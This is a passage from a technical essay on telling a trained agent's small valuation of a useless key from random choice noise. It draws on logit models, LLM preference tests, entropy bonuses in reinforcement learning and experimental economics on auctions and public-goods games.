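Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used direct reading to measure preferences. They asked twelve non-reasoning models to choose between investment portfolios and answer with a single letter. Each portfolio had an expected return of 2–18% and a standard deviation of 10–55%. They recorded the logits for the seven models with public weights, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, and mostly estimated the probabilities for the five closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet,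 from repeated answers at a temperature of 1.

Softmax decoding is exactly a random-utility model with Gumbel shocks, in which the logits are the values and the temperature T is the noise scale. The researcher observes the logits and sets the temperature, whereas an economist studying people has to infer the values and the noise scale from their choices.

The equivalence comes from softmax, though, so it holds even for a network with random weights. To treat the logits as utilities, Buchanan and Foster assume that each logit is κ times the option's value plus a constant shared by every option in the same prompt. They check this assumption with six tests, each with a perfect score of 1.

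| Test | What a coherent chooser would do | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer only with a letter on the menu | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Choose equally often between two identical portfolios | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk | 1.00 for all |
| Transitivity | Favour A over C if it favours A over B and B over C | 0.86 to 1.00 |
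| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.00 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins the menu | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The models rank portfolios sensibly, but the strength of their preferences depends on things that should be irrelevant. The lowest independence score, 0.12, corresponds to a change of about 2.7 in the log-odds between two portfolios when an option that nobody should want is added. In the key test, an extra object in the room could similarly shift the choice between the key and the direct route.

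The most common irrelevant influence was an option's position on the menu. Buchanan and Foster presented every menu a second time with the portfolios swapped. Position adds the same amount to the first option's logit in both versions, while the difference in value changes sign. Half the difference between the two logit gaps therefore leaves only the difference in value. All the tests except completeness and reflexivity use these corrected gaps, so the good scores partly reflect the correction.

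Data in their appendix show that position can affect choices between different portfolios, although they play this down in the main text, saying that position governs choices only when the portfolios are identical and so has no economic consequence. For the seven open models, they counted how often the choice stayed in the same position after the swap. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better in both respects. It happened in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios had equal estimated utility but were not the same. The position effect therefore appears as the agent nears indifference, because a large difference in value no longer hides it. This is a serious difficulty for the key test, since a small v brings the agent close to indifference on the same short detours that could reveal v.

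A tester can't safely measure the position effect once and subtract it everywhere, because it can change between menu sets. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, the average effect favoured the first option by 0.30 logits on one set and the second option by 0.97 logits on another. Testers can avoid this problem by swapping positions on every menu or, in a grid world, by mirroring every room.

The sampling temperature T does not by itself determine the noise scale τ, which equals T/κ in units of value. Buchanan and Foster modelled a portfolio's value as its expected return minus β times the average squared return, so one unit of value is one percentage point of expected return. They estimated that every model was averse to risk, with β varying almost fourfold between models. Their estimates of κ varied much more, from 0.039 to 1.48 logits per unit of value. At a temperature of 1, these estimates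 imply a noise scale of about 0.7 percentage points for one model and 26 for another.

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether their method recovers a preference they had trained into a model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (continued its training on new examples) towards a β of 0.0001 in one version and 0.0045 in another. On menus outside the training set, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.004560. They say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors the estimates are about 4 and 3.5 standard errors off. Both errors are tiny compared with the gap between the targets, so the two versions are still easy to tell apart. Reflexivity also rose to about 0.99 in both, which is not very surprising because the training explicitly penalised position effects. This shows that the method can recover a trained preference of the form it assumes. The equivalent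 for keys would be to train an agent with a small known reward for them and check that the test finds it.

### When the model reasons first

Reading the choice probabilities directly works for these portfolios because the model answers with a single token. Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, and the action then mostly repeats its conclusion. Arghal and colleagues found that the probability of the action token approached 1 after the reasoning, which made it a poor measure of the agent's uncertainty. They instead estimated the action probabilities from how often the agent took each action over repeated runs.

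The randomness now enters earlier, when the chain is sampled. The probability of fetching the key is the sum, over all possible chains, of the chain's probability times the probability of fetching the key after that chain. If the last token is always nearly certain, this sum is about equal to the total probability of the chains that end with a decision to fetch the key. There are far too many chains to list, so the tester has to sample them and accept the sampling error.

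Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always produce the agent's most likely decision, because it picks the most likely token at each step. Suppose that at temperature 1, 40% of the agent's chains of thought open with a remark about the key and always end with fetching it, while three other openings, at 20% each, lead straight to the square. At temperature zero, the agent always opens with the remark about the key, so it fetches the key every time, even though it goes straight to the square in 60% of runs at temperature 1.

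Reasoning can make a model more sensitive to position. Buchanan and Foster had four of their models explain themselves before choosing. The position effect grew in three of them (from 0.17 to 2.63 logits in Llama 3.1 8B), and in the fourth it reversed direction and became larger. Part of this increase could be greater certainty in the final answer, which also raises κ, but the effect was still larger in all four models after dividing by κ. In Llama, it rose from the equivalent of about 4.5 percentage points of return to 14. A tester who lets an agent reason therefore needs to mirror the rooms as well as repeat the runs.

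## Can random errors alone look like willingness to pay?

Suppose the key is worth nothing to the agent, and the agent has no bias towards it. In a room without a door, the best policy never fetches the key, so the agent can only err by picking it up. Each pickup gives up some task reward. A tester who averages this lost reward over many trials will therefore get a positive number unless the agent makes no errors.

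Under the logit rule, with v at zero, the average payment per trial at price c is c/(1 + exp(c/τ)). It peaks at about 0.28τ, when the price is about 1.28τ, and falls at higher prices because the agent rarely makes such large mistakes. With a τ of 0.02, the peak is 0.0056 per trial, at a detour of about three steps. The largest payment is even more misleading than the average because it tends to grow with the number of trials. This agent makes the eight-step detour only 2.7% of the time, but in 100 trials it has a 93% chance of making it at least once. It would then seem willing to pay 0.072 for a worthless key.

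Economists know this problem from games in which people can contribute to a common fund. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998) point out in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games* that if the best contribution is zero, any noise biases contributions upward.

The bias reverses if the key lies on the shortest path and the agent has to walk around it to avoid it. Every error then avoids the key, so the same agent seems to dislike keys. If v and the bias are both zero, the logit rule predicts that the agent avoids the key in this room as often as it fetches it in a room where fetching takes a detour that loses the same amount. For a four-step detour (a loss of 0.036) and a τ of 0.02, both rates are 14%. If v is 0.03 instead, the agent fetches the key 43% of the time when fetching takes the detour, and avoids it only 4% of the time when avoiding does.

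### Many chances to slip

A low error rate per decision can produce a high pickup rate per episode. Suppose the agent walks down a corridor with ten junctions. At each one it can go straight or turn into a side passage, where it collects a key after one step. With ε-greedy exploration at 0.05, it acts at random 5% of the time, and half of those random actions are wrong turns, so the probability of a wrong turn is 2.5% at each junction. The probability of at least one wrong turn in the corridor is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. It rises to 40% with 20 junctions and 72% with 50.

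In longer corridors, the share of episodes with a pickup rises even though the rate per junction stays the same. A tester who reports only the share could wrongly conclude that long corridors make the agent value keys. Nearly all of these pickups are of keys right next to the route, because ε-greedy's random actions rarely add up to a long detour.

Softmax policies are different because their errors depend on how much each step loses. Suppose the key is four cells down a side passage. The whole detour takes eight steps and loses 0.072, but that loss is spread over several decisions. Each step further in also requires a step back, and together they lose 0.018. With a τ of 0.02, the agent takes such a step 29% of the time. If it decides again at every cell whether to go further in or turn back, it reaches the key in 1.6% of its visits to the junction, compared with 2.7% under the logit rule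 if it makes a single choice between the two routes. With ten such passages, the step-by-step agent collects at least one key in 15% of episodes.

### A demand curve without demand

It may seem that an agent which buys less as the price rises must be weighing the price against something it wants. Under the logit rule, however, an agent that wants nothing but the square does the same, because it makes cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. This is how often two agents with a τ of 0.1 fetch the key, if neither has a bias:

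| Price of the key | Agent with v = 0 | Agent with v = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 45% | 57% |
| 0.05 | 38% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 27% | 38% |
| 0.20 | 12% | 18% |
| 0.50 | 0.7% | 1.1% |

Both columns fall steeply, and a tester who saw only one of them might well call it a demand curve. The slope depends on τ. The valuation shifts the whole curve along the price axis by 0.05, so the two agents differ in how often they fetch the key at a given price. Without a bias, and with noise that favours neither option, an agent with a v of zero never fetches the key more than half the time at a positive price. The second agent fetches it slightly more than half the time at a price of 0.02.

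Sensitivity to price would support the valuation hypothesis only if it remains after subtracting the noise rate, which the tester has to work out separately for each price.

### Symmetric noise that pushes choices one way

So far, the noise has affected only the choice. Noise can also affect the quantities the agent uses to compute its values, and this noise can shift choices in one direction even if it is symmetric.

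*Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2017) gives the example of a choice between $5 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. A person values an amount of money x at x^α, so she prefers the sure $5 when α is below 1 and the gamble when it is above 1. Her α varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 from trial to trial, with an average of 0.9, so she prefers the sure $5 in 60% of trials. But when logit noise with a scale of 1 is added to her choices, she takes the gamble 53% of the time.

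Neither kind of noise would do this alone. She would take the gamble in 40% of trials if only α varied, and in 43% if α stayed at 0.9 and only the logit noise remained. The two together do it because, as Bhatia and Loomes explained in *Noisy Parameters in Risky Choice* (2016), the difference in utility is a convex function of α. The gamble is better by 3.0 units when α is 1.4, but worse by only 0.65 when α is 0.4. The logit noise therefore often overturns the small disadvantage but seldom the large advantage.

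Whether her choices misrepresent her preference is debatable. At her typical α, the sure payment has the higher utility, but averaged over all her values of α, the gamble's utility is higher by about 0.18 units. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues define preference by the average value difference, and by that standard the 53% is consistent with her preference.

The key is a less debatable case, because the fluctuating quantity may have nothing to do with liking keys. Suppose the agent cannot see the whole room and on each trial forms a noisy impression of whether it will meet a locked door. The key seems useless when the agent expects no locked door, but it never seems worse than useless, so symmetric noise in the impression becomes one-sided noise in the key's apparent usefulness. If this usefulness is zero in half the trials and spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 in the rest, an agent with a τ of 0.02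 makes a four-step detour 38% of the time, compared with 14% if it always knew that the key was useless. Its v is zero in both cases, because it wants the key only as a means.

Differences in noise can also look like differences in preference. Bhatia and Loomes imagine a man who takes the gamble 53% of the time and a woman who takes it 47% of the time. If his α varies as above and hers is constant, his average α is about 0.9 and hers about 0.95, so he is more risk-averse than she is even though he takes the gamble more often. A tester who compares two checkpoints of an agent could likewise mistake noise for preference, since the pickup rate may rise only because the later checkpoint's estimates fluctuate more.

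### Do payments that lose almost nothing count?

Experimental economists argued about a similar problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. In the laboratory, the experimenter privately tells each bidder what the item is worth to her, and the winner keeps the difference between that value and her bid. If four bidders care only about their average winnings and the values are spread evenly between zero and $10, in equilibrium each bids three quarters of her value. James Cox, Vernon Smith and James Walker repeatedly found that people bid more than this theory predicts, and proposed risk aversion as one explanation.

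Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, objected that researchers were measuring errors by how far the bids were from the prediction. He thought it more natural to measure how much expected payoff the bidders lost. A bidder with a value of $5 should bid $3.75, which earns her 15.6 cents on average. If she bids $4.00, she earns 15.2 cents on average, so bidding 25 cents too high costs her less than half a cent. Harrison concluded that, when errors are measured by lost payoff, the evidence was too weak to reject the simple models of bidding. Economists call this the flat-maximum critique because the payoff hardly changes near its peak.

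Harrison (1994), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Experimentalists*, states the requirement more generally. Making the predicted choice may have some subjective cost δ, such as the effort of working it out. An experiment counts against a theory only if the predicted choice pays better than the observed one by more than δ. Nobody has an objective measure of δ, so he recommends that experimenters report the range of δ for which their design meets this condition.

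Harrison also warns about forcing people to choose when they are indifferent. In the Allais paradox, people choose between lotteries twice, and expected-utility theory says the two choices should agree. An indifferent person who flips a coin each time will violate the theory half the time, and in a study of 236 students with hypothetical prizes, 50.4% did. But 86.5% of the violations were of the same type, whereas coin flips would have divided them about equally. Harrison considers the coin-flip explanation too strong. Likewise, we learn little from an agent that fetches a key about half the time when it gives up almost nothing to do so. A consistent preference for the key over an object that takes the same small sacrifice to fetch would be harder to explain by indifference.

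The *American Economic Review* published Harrison's article and, in 1992, several replies to it. In one, also titled *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, Cox, Smith and Walker (1992) argued that expected-utility theory gives no meaning to a "small" loss of utility. Multiplying a person's utilities by a thousand makes every loss a thousand times larger but changes none of the theory's predictions. The standard theory also predicts that people will choose the best bid however flat the payoff curve is. If the size of the loss does affect their decisions, as Cox, Smith and Walker believed, then something besides money must matter to them.

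They also pointed out that Harrison had reported only median losses. A median bid seldom wins an auction, so even a badly wrong one loses little. They quoted Daniel Friedman's comment that by this reasoning the errors would look negligible even if four or more people bid at random between zero and their own values. The total losses were substantial. In one series, participants earned an average of $22.48 per experiment, while risk-neutral bidding would have earned them $48.42.

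Their most direct evidence came from raising the stakes. Tripling every payoff also triples the money lost by a given mistake, but it had no significant effect on bids, and neither did multiplying payoffs by up to 20 in later experiments. If overbidding were mostly carelessness about small sums, it should have shrunk. By contrast, in Harrison's own lottery experiment, which had only 20 students in each condition, violations of expected-utility theory fell from 35% with hypothetical payoffs to 15% with real ones.

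John Kagel and Alvin Roth reformulated Harrison's critique in another reply. According to Cox and colleagues, Kagel and Roth found that bids tended to be proportionally closer to the risk-neutral prediction when the item was worth more to the bidder. Cox and colleagues disputed much of this analysis but accepted a point close to Harrison's, that a minority of people made "throwaway bids" at low values because they had little to win or lose and did not take the auction seriously.

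A later experiment suggests that both sides were partly right. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions*, made overbidding less costly in one treatment than in another. People overbid in both, but more where it was less costly. Random error that responded only to cost would explain this difference, but a model with both noise and risk aversion fitted the bids much more closely than random error alone. A model in which people enjoy winning fitted reasonably well, though significantly worse than risk aversion.

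A two-step detour loses the agent 0.018, so under Harrison's objection it is evidence that the agent values the key only if we assume that δ is below 0.018. We have reason to take this objection seriously for a trained agent, even without appealing to effort or boredom, because training removes mistakes that lose little after it removes those that lose more.

The reply by Cox and colleagues means that 0.018 is small or large only relative to some unit, and the logit rule supplies a natural one, the agent's own noise scale τ. Suppose an agent makes the two-step detour 20% of the time. If its τ is 0.1, an agent with a v of zero would do so 46% of the time, so the detours are not evidence of a positive v. If its τ is 0.003, an agent with a v of zero would do so only 0.25% of the time. The observed rate is about 80 times higher, which is strong evidence of a positive v. Unfortunately, a small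 v changes the pickup rate most at low prices, where noise also produces the most pickups.

Raising the stakes is less useful with keys than it was with auctions. A trained policy network usually doesn't observe the reward, so changing the reward after training doesn't affect its behaviour. A language model can be told in its prompt that each step now loses three times as much reward, but this triples the reward lost by picking up the key without changing v, so pickups should become rarer under both hypotheses. In the auctions, overbidding could persist after the payoffs were tripled because the kind of risk aversion that Cox and colleagues assumed scales with the payoffs, whereas a fixed liking for the key would not.

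A better template for the key test is their work on whether people enjoy winning for its own sake. They modelled this enjoyment as a fixed bonus added to the money from a win. To test the model, they paid people a known lump sum for winning against computerised bidders, or charged them a fee. Bids moved as predicted in 35 of 45 cases. The equivalent for a key is a simulated agent with a known v.

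### Simulating an agent that does not value the key

The pickup rate from noise alone depends on the layout, the number of opportunities, and whether the agent decides once or at every step. Simulating this rate is usually easier than deriving it. To do so, the tester builds an agent with v = 0, gives it the real agent's noise, and runs it in the same rooms.

For a small grid, she first calculates how much reward each action leads to from each position, assuming that only the square counts and the agent makes no further mistakes. These values give the exact loss from each wrong move. She then adds the kind of randomness the real agent has. If the developer left ε-greedy exploration on, its rate is known. If the agent samples from a softmax policy, the simulated agent can choose actions by applying the logit rule to the calculated values.

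The tester has to estimate the noise scale τ from choices that don't involve keys, such as choices between a short and a long route to the square. Otherwise the estimate will include the effect of any value the agent places on keys. Suppose the real agent has a v of 0.03 and a τ of 0.02, so it makes a four-step detour for the key 43% of the time. A tester who assumes that v is zero and fits τ to this rate will get 0.12, six times the true value, and conclude that noise alone explains the detours. With v at zero and the correct τ, a simulated agent makes the detour only 14% of the time if it makes a single choice between the routes.

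The simulated agent should have the same starting positions, time limit, and rule for counting pickups as the real one. If the real agent collects a key automatically by stepping on it, the simulated one must too. If picking up the key takes a separate action, counting every visit to the key's cell would make the baseline too high. Running the whole simulated test many times gives the average pickup rate under noise and shows how much the rate varies between tests of the same size.

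A language model has no table of action values, but the tester can measure how often it leaves the shortest path in rooms without a key and make the simulated agent err at the same rate. If those errors are independent, though, the simulation will produce far too few long detours, such as four wrong moves in a row, because a model that has written a plan to go left may follow it for several steps. The tester can preserve this pattern by replaying whole wrong turns from the keyless rooms, including how far the model went before turning back.

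The agent may also make more random errors in the test than in the familiar rooms where noise was measured. If every training room had a door, a room without one is unusual, and the agent may be less accurate there whether or not it cares about keys. The keyless rooms should therefore lack a door too.

Before using the baseline, the tester can check the procedure on simulated agents whose values she knows. Bhatia and Loomes did this for attitudes to risk. They simulated people with a known average α that varied from trial to trial, then estimated α from their choices. The estimates were close to the truth when the fitted model allowed for this variation. When the model included only response noise, very risk-averse people seemed less averse than they were, and risk-neutral people seemed risk-averse. For the key, the tester would simulate some agents with a v of zero and others with a v of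 0.03, including some whose estimates of the key's usefulness fluctuate. If her analysis gives a positive v for simulated agents that have none, it will also give one for the real agent, even if that agent has none.

The answer may still depend on the noise model. In the corridor with ten side passages and a key four cells down each, an agent that reconsiders at every step collects a key in 15% of episodes. With the same τ, an agent that makes one choice at each junction does so in 24%. If the real agent collects a key in 20% of episodes, that is more than noise predicts under the first model and less than it predicts under the second. Harrison's advice about δ applies here too, so the tester should report the result for every noise model that fits the agent's choices in rooms without keys.

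## Can a training bonus for randomness make a useless object worth taking?

The noisy agents considered so far gain nothing from being random. Many developers, however, add a training bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out, mainly so that the agent keeps exploring. An agent trained with this bonus can favour situations that give it more choice. If holding a key gives it an extra action, it may give up task reward for the key even in a room without a door.

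### The soft value of a state

The bonus is a weight α times the policy's entropy, H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a. Entropy is zero if the agent is certain to take one action, and ln 2, or 0.69, if it is equally likely to take either of two. In entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, the agent maximises the expected sum of reward plus αH over all its steps.

Let Q(a) be the value of taking action a, including everything the agent expects to collect afterwards. The agent then wants the probabilities that maximise Σ π(a)Q(a) + αH. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, find them by comparing any policy π with the softmax policy π\*(a) = exp(Q(a)/α)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(Q(a)/α) over all actions. Taking logarithms gives Q(a) = α ln π\*(a) + α ln Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

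Σ π(a)Q(a) + αH = α ln Z − α Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π\*(a)].

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. So the softmax policy is the best one, and the state is worth

V = α ln Σ exp(Q(a)/α).

This is the soft value of the state. The policy follows the logit rule with a noise scale τ equal to α. As α shrinks to zero, the soft value approaches the largest Q(a), which is the value ordinary reinforcement learning uses.

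### Two names for the same move

Suppose the last step to the square normally allows only one action, "step forward". An agent holding a key can also choose "use key", but in a room without a door this just moves it forward, so the key doesn't let the agent do anything new.

If an agent has one action worth Q, the soft value is Q. If it has two actions each worth Q, the soft value is α ln(2 exp(Q/α)), or Q + α ln 2. When α is 0.1, a second action that makes the same move adds 0.069. Suppose a key provides that second action, and taking the key reduces reward by 0.05. Ignoring discounting, taking it is better by 0.019, and the agent takes it in 55% of cases. Without the added 0.069, taking the key would be worse by 0.05, and the agent would take it in 38% of cases.

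A tester can't remove the 0.069 premium by making the agent always choose its top-scoring action. Training has already added the premium to the agent's values, so the agent would then take the key every time.

The premium also adds up across steps, so if "use key" duplicated a move at each of the last ten, the premium would total 0.69. But in Door Key the agent has the same list of actions whether or not it holds the key, so a useless key should add almost nothing in this way.

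### Places where mistakes lose little

The soft value is higher where the agent has more actions, and also where it can act randomly without losing much reward. The second effect can lead an agent to choose a worse place.

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which an action is any number between −1 and 1. Negative numbers lead to a good state, and the rest lead to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. With α at 1, the best policy in the good state almost always picks from the narrow range, so its entropy is about ln 0.2, or −1.61 (entropy can be negative for continuous actions). Ignoring discounting, the good state therefore has a soft value of about 1 − 1.61 = −0.61. In the bad state the agent can act completely at random,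 which gives that state a higher soft value of −1 + 0.69 = −0.31.

When Zhang and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, a widely used method with an entropy bonus, its policy settled in the middle of the range that leads to the bad state. Another common method, PPO, learned to go to the good state. The two methods differ in other ways too, but the calculation shows that soft actor-critic converges to this preference, so too little training isn't the cause. However, an α of 1 is very large when the best possible reward is 1, and a smaller α would reverse the ranking.

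A detour can also be attractive because it lasts longer. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, built a chain of five positions in which the agent loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the far end. With α at 0.2, an agent acting at random earns an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, so it gains a net 0.09 for every step it doesn't finish. Soft actor-critic with this fixed α hardly ever learned to finish.

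In Door Key with a limit of 100 steps, each step reduces the reward by only 0.009. If the entropy bonus has a weight α of 0.1, an entropy of 0.09 offsets that loss, which is roughly the entropy of a policy that picks a second action 2% of the time. The agent would then have a reason to take extra steps, including those needed to fetch a key, but it would be just as willing to make a detour that led to nothing.

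### When the bonus stays in the current step

Both effects occur only if the training method counts future entropy as part of the return, as soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic do. Other methods, including the usual versions of PPO and A3C, add the bonus only to the loss for the current step. Schulman and colleagues call this the "naive" version because it ignores how an action affects entropy at later steps.

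With the one-step version, an agent holding the key is still equally likely to choose "step forward" or "use key" on its last move. But the value it learns for that position includes only task reward, so the premium doesn't affect the earlier decision about whether to take the key. The agent takes the key in 38% of cases.

Suppose the last step also allows a mistake that loses 0.1. An agent with an α of 0.1 makes this mistake 27% of the time if it has one correct action, and 16% if it has two, so the duplicate reduces its average loss of task reward by 0.011. Under the one-step bonus, the key is worth about that much because it makes the agent less error-prone. If the return includes entropy, the key is worth 0.055, of which only 0.011 is task reward.

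Yu and colleagues isolated the difference by removing entropy from the return in soft actor-critic while keeping it in the one-step loss and leaving all other settings alone. The new version learned to finish the chain, and it performed about as well as the original or better across their larger set of control tasks. But Schulman and colleagues found that counting future entropy worked equally well or possibly better on Atari games, with a much smaller weight of 0.01. A developer can probably avoid the premium without losing much performance, but this may depend on the task.

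### An argument that the bonus is rational

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the bonus from axioms about how an agent should choose, so it can be more than a training trick.

Soft values conflict with expected-utility theory, in which a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes. A random choice between two equally valuable actions should be worth no more than either one, but its soft value is higher by α ln 2. Pitis applies the averaging rule only to chance events in the environment and gives the agent's own choices separate axioms. The first is a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, in which the ratio between two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference in their values. Under the second, an action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if the action were removed. Two further conditions require that better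 actions get higher probabilities and that improving an action never makes a state worse.

If the choice rule covers at least three actions, the softmax formula follows from the first axiom. The odds of A over B, multiplied by the odds of B over C, must equal the odds of A over C, and only an exponential function of the value differences satisfies this. The second axiom then implies that removing an action the agent takes with probability p lowers the value of the state by −α ln(1 − p). Adding up these amounts one action at a time gives the soft value.

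A tester who can read the agent's probabilities can use this formula. When α is 0.1, an extra action the agent takes half the time adds 0.069, but one it takes 1% of the time adds only 0.001.

Pitis interprets the bonus as an "option premium", the value of choosing an action rather than having it imposed. On this interpretation, the designer decides whether an agent should have the premium. Pitis assumes that choosing is valuable rather than showing it, and acknowledges that the second axiom is a strong assumption on which much of the argument depends.

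The axioms also fail for redundant actions, as with the red and blue buses. In Pitis's example, a language model has eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other, and softmax gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91%. The suggested remedy is again nested logit. If "step forward" and "use key" formed a group with a noise scale of 0.01, the duplicate would add 0.007 instead of 0.069, and this amount would shrink to zero as the scale did.

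Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, show that redundant actions can ruin an agent's performance. Their agent had to get from the bottom right corner of a four-room grid to the top left, and they gave it many copies of the action "right". As the number of copies grew, soft actor-critic stopped reaching the goal. They propose rewarding the entropy of the next state instead of the action, so two actions that lead to the same place count as one. The duplicate that comes with the key would then earn no bonus.

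### Is the premium a real valuation?

There is a good case that the agent values the key. It gives up task reward to take the key, does so less often as the amount it must give up rises, and is indifferent when that amount is 0.069. This fits the definition of v, which covers any worth beyond the key's contribution to the task. Taking the key is also not a mistake by the standard the agent was trained on, which included entropy.

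Random-utility theory gives another reason to want spare options. In the model of Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, the agent knows its utility shocks but the observer does not. The agent therefore prefers having two options that are equally good on average to having one, because it can take whichever it likes better at the time. With independent Gumbel shocks, the second option adds exactly τ ln 2 to the agent's expected utility.

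But this reasoning applies to the key only if the shocks represent something that matters to the agent. "Step forward" and "use key" put the agent in the same cell with the same reward every time. Merging them into one action would remove the premium without reducing the reward the agent can earn in the task. Pitis proves that increasing α never increases the average task reward in a given environment.

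Noisy choice doesn't have to come with the premium either. The usual logit model of repeated decisions implies that an agent always wants more options, but *Dynamic Logit With Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) generalises it to agents that prefer to have poor options removed. A tester therefore can't infer from softmax behaviour alone whether the agent would give up anything for an extra action.

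I think the premium is real but is not a valuation of the key. The agent would give up as much for any object, such as a lever, that added the same action. The key is still a means, but now to entropy rather than to the square. A tester who wants to know whether the agent values keys should measure the premium separately and subtract it.

### Varying α and removing the extra action

If the agent takes the key only because it adds a duplicate action, the loss of reward at which it is indifferent to taking the key is α ln 2, which doubles when α doubles. If it values only the key itself, this loss is v at every α. If both motives are present, the loss is v + α ln 2. The tester can therefore train agents with several values of α, plot this loss against α, and fit a straight line, whose intercept at α = 0 is v.

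Comparing pickup rates at one price is less reliable, because α also sets how random the choices are. These are the predicted rates at a price of 0.05:

| α | Indifference price with premium only | Neither premium nor v | Premium only | v = 0.069 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 27% | 42% | 59% |
| 0.10 | 0.069 | 38% | 55% | 55% |
| 0.20 | 0.139 | 44% | 61% | 52% |

The rate rises with α even for an agent with neither motive. At an α of 0.1, the premium and the valuation are indistinguishable. They are easier to tell apart when the key is free. An agent with only the premium takes a free key two thirds of the time at every α, while an agent with only a v of 0.069 takes it 80% of the time at an α of 0.05 and 59% at 0.2.

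The tester has to keep the reward scale fixed, because doubling both α and all the rewards leaves the policy unchanged. She also needs to know α throughout training. Soft actor-critic often adjusts α automatically, starting high and lowering it, and behavior learned early can persist. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, a walking robot learned to do the splits and stay on the ground, which prolonged the episode and earned it a larger entropy bonus. It took a long time to recover even after the bonus had become very small.

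For language models, developers more often penalise the KL divergence from a reference model than reward entropy directly. Having more actions available then brings no bonus in itself, but the reference model's tendencies persist. If the reference model favours taking the key by three to one, an agent with an α of 0.1 is indifferent between taking and leaving it when taking it loses 0.11 of reward. This amount also grows in proportion to α, so in an experiment that varies α, the inherited tendency would look like the effect of an entropy bonus.

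In the second part of the test, the tester offers some keys that add an action and others that add none. An agent that wants only the extra action should ignore the second kind, apart from ordinary noise, while an agent that values keys, or has inherited a habit of fetching them, should go for both. The two kinds should look different, and both should appear in training. If every training key added an action, the network may have learned a high value for holding any key and could apply it to keys that add nothing.

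## How have experiments on people separated a small value from error?

A person who gives a few cents to a stranger in a laboratory may care about the stranger or may have made a mistake. A tester faces the same problem with an agent that fetches a useless key. Economists and psychologists have worked on this problem for longer, and several of their experimental designs suit trained agents with some changes.

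### Changing something that noise ignores

In a public-goods game, each member of a group divides some tokens between herself and a common fund. A token in the fund pays every member something, but it pays the giver less than she would get by keeping it. A player who wants only her own money should give nothing, so any tokens she gives by mistake look like generosity.

Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, separated a small value from error by varying the giver's loss and the others' gain independently. They gave 32 undergraduates 25 tokens for each of ten decisions. A player who kept a token earned 5 cents. A player who gave it away got back 4 or 2 cents, a loss of 1 or 3 cents, and each other member of the group received between 2 and 12 cents. Groups had two or four members. The players learned nothing about each other's choices between decisions, and a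 die picked the one decision that counted, so nobody could give in order to encourage others to give back.

Under the logit rule, the probability of giving x tokens is proportional to exp(U/μ), where U is the player's utility in cents and μ is the noise scale. For a selfish player, each token given lowers U by 1 or 3 cents, and the others' gain does not affect U. Her giving therefore depends on her own loss but not on whether the others gain 2 cents or 12. If she counts the others' earnings with a weight a, each token also raises U by a times the total the others receive from it, so her giving should rise with their gain.

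The table shows the average number of tokens people gave. The last column is calculated for a selfish player with the noise that Goeree and colleagues estimated.

| Giver's loss per token, group size | Others gain 2 cents each | 4 cents | 6 cents | 12 cents | Noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent, two people | 6.7 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 14.5 | 9.6 |
| 1 cent, four people | 10.7 | 10.6 | 14.3 | – | 9.6 |
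| 3 cents, two people | – | – | 7.7 | – | 5.4 |
| 3 cents, four people | 4.9 | – | 10.5 | – | 5.4 |

People gave more when giving cost them less, for example 10.7 tokens instead of 4.9 in groups of four. Both noise and altruism would produce this result, so it does not help to choose between them. People also gave more, though unevenly, when the others gained more from it, which noise of this kind cannot explain.

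Goeree and colleagues estimated a at 0.10, with a standard error of 0.01, and the noise scale at 19 cents, with a standard error of 3. The typical participant would therefore give up at most 10 cents for someone else to get a dollar. Most of the giving came from noise. Participants gave 10.4 tokens on average over the ten decisions, and a selfish player with the same noise would have given 8.4. An experimenter who looked only at the average would have overestimated their altruism several times over.

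The design does not rule out every kind of error. A player who misread the others' return as partly her own would respond to it without caring about them. All ten decisions were also on the same handout, so a player could easily notice the changes and feel that she ought to react.

A key has no recipient whose gain the tester could vary. An agent's v is more like what economists call warm glow, a fixed satisfaction from giving, however much it helps. Goeree and colleagues found that warm glow alone fitted the choices worse than altruism did, and when they added it to the altruism model, its estimate was not significantly different from zero. But their design was good at detecting altruism because altruism, unlike warm glow, responds to how much others gain.

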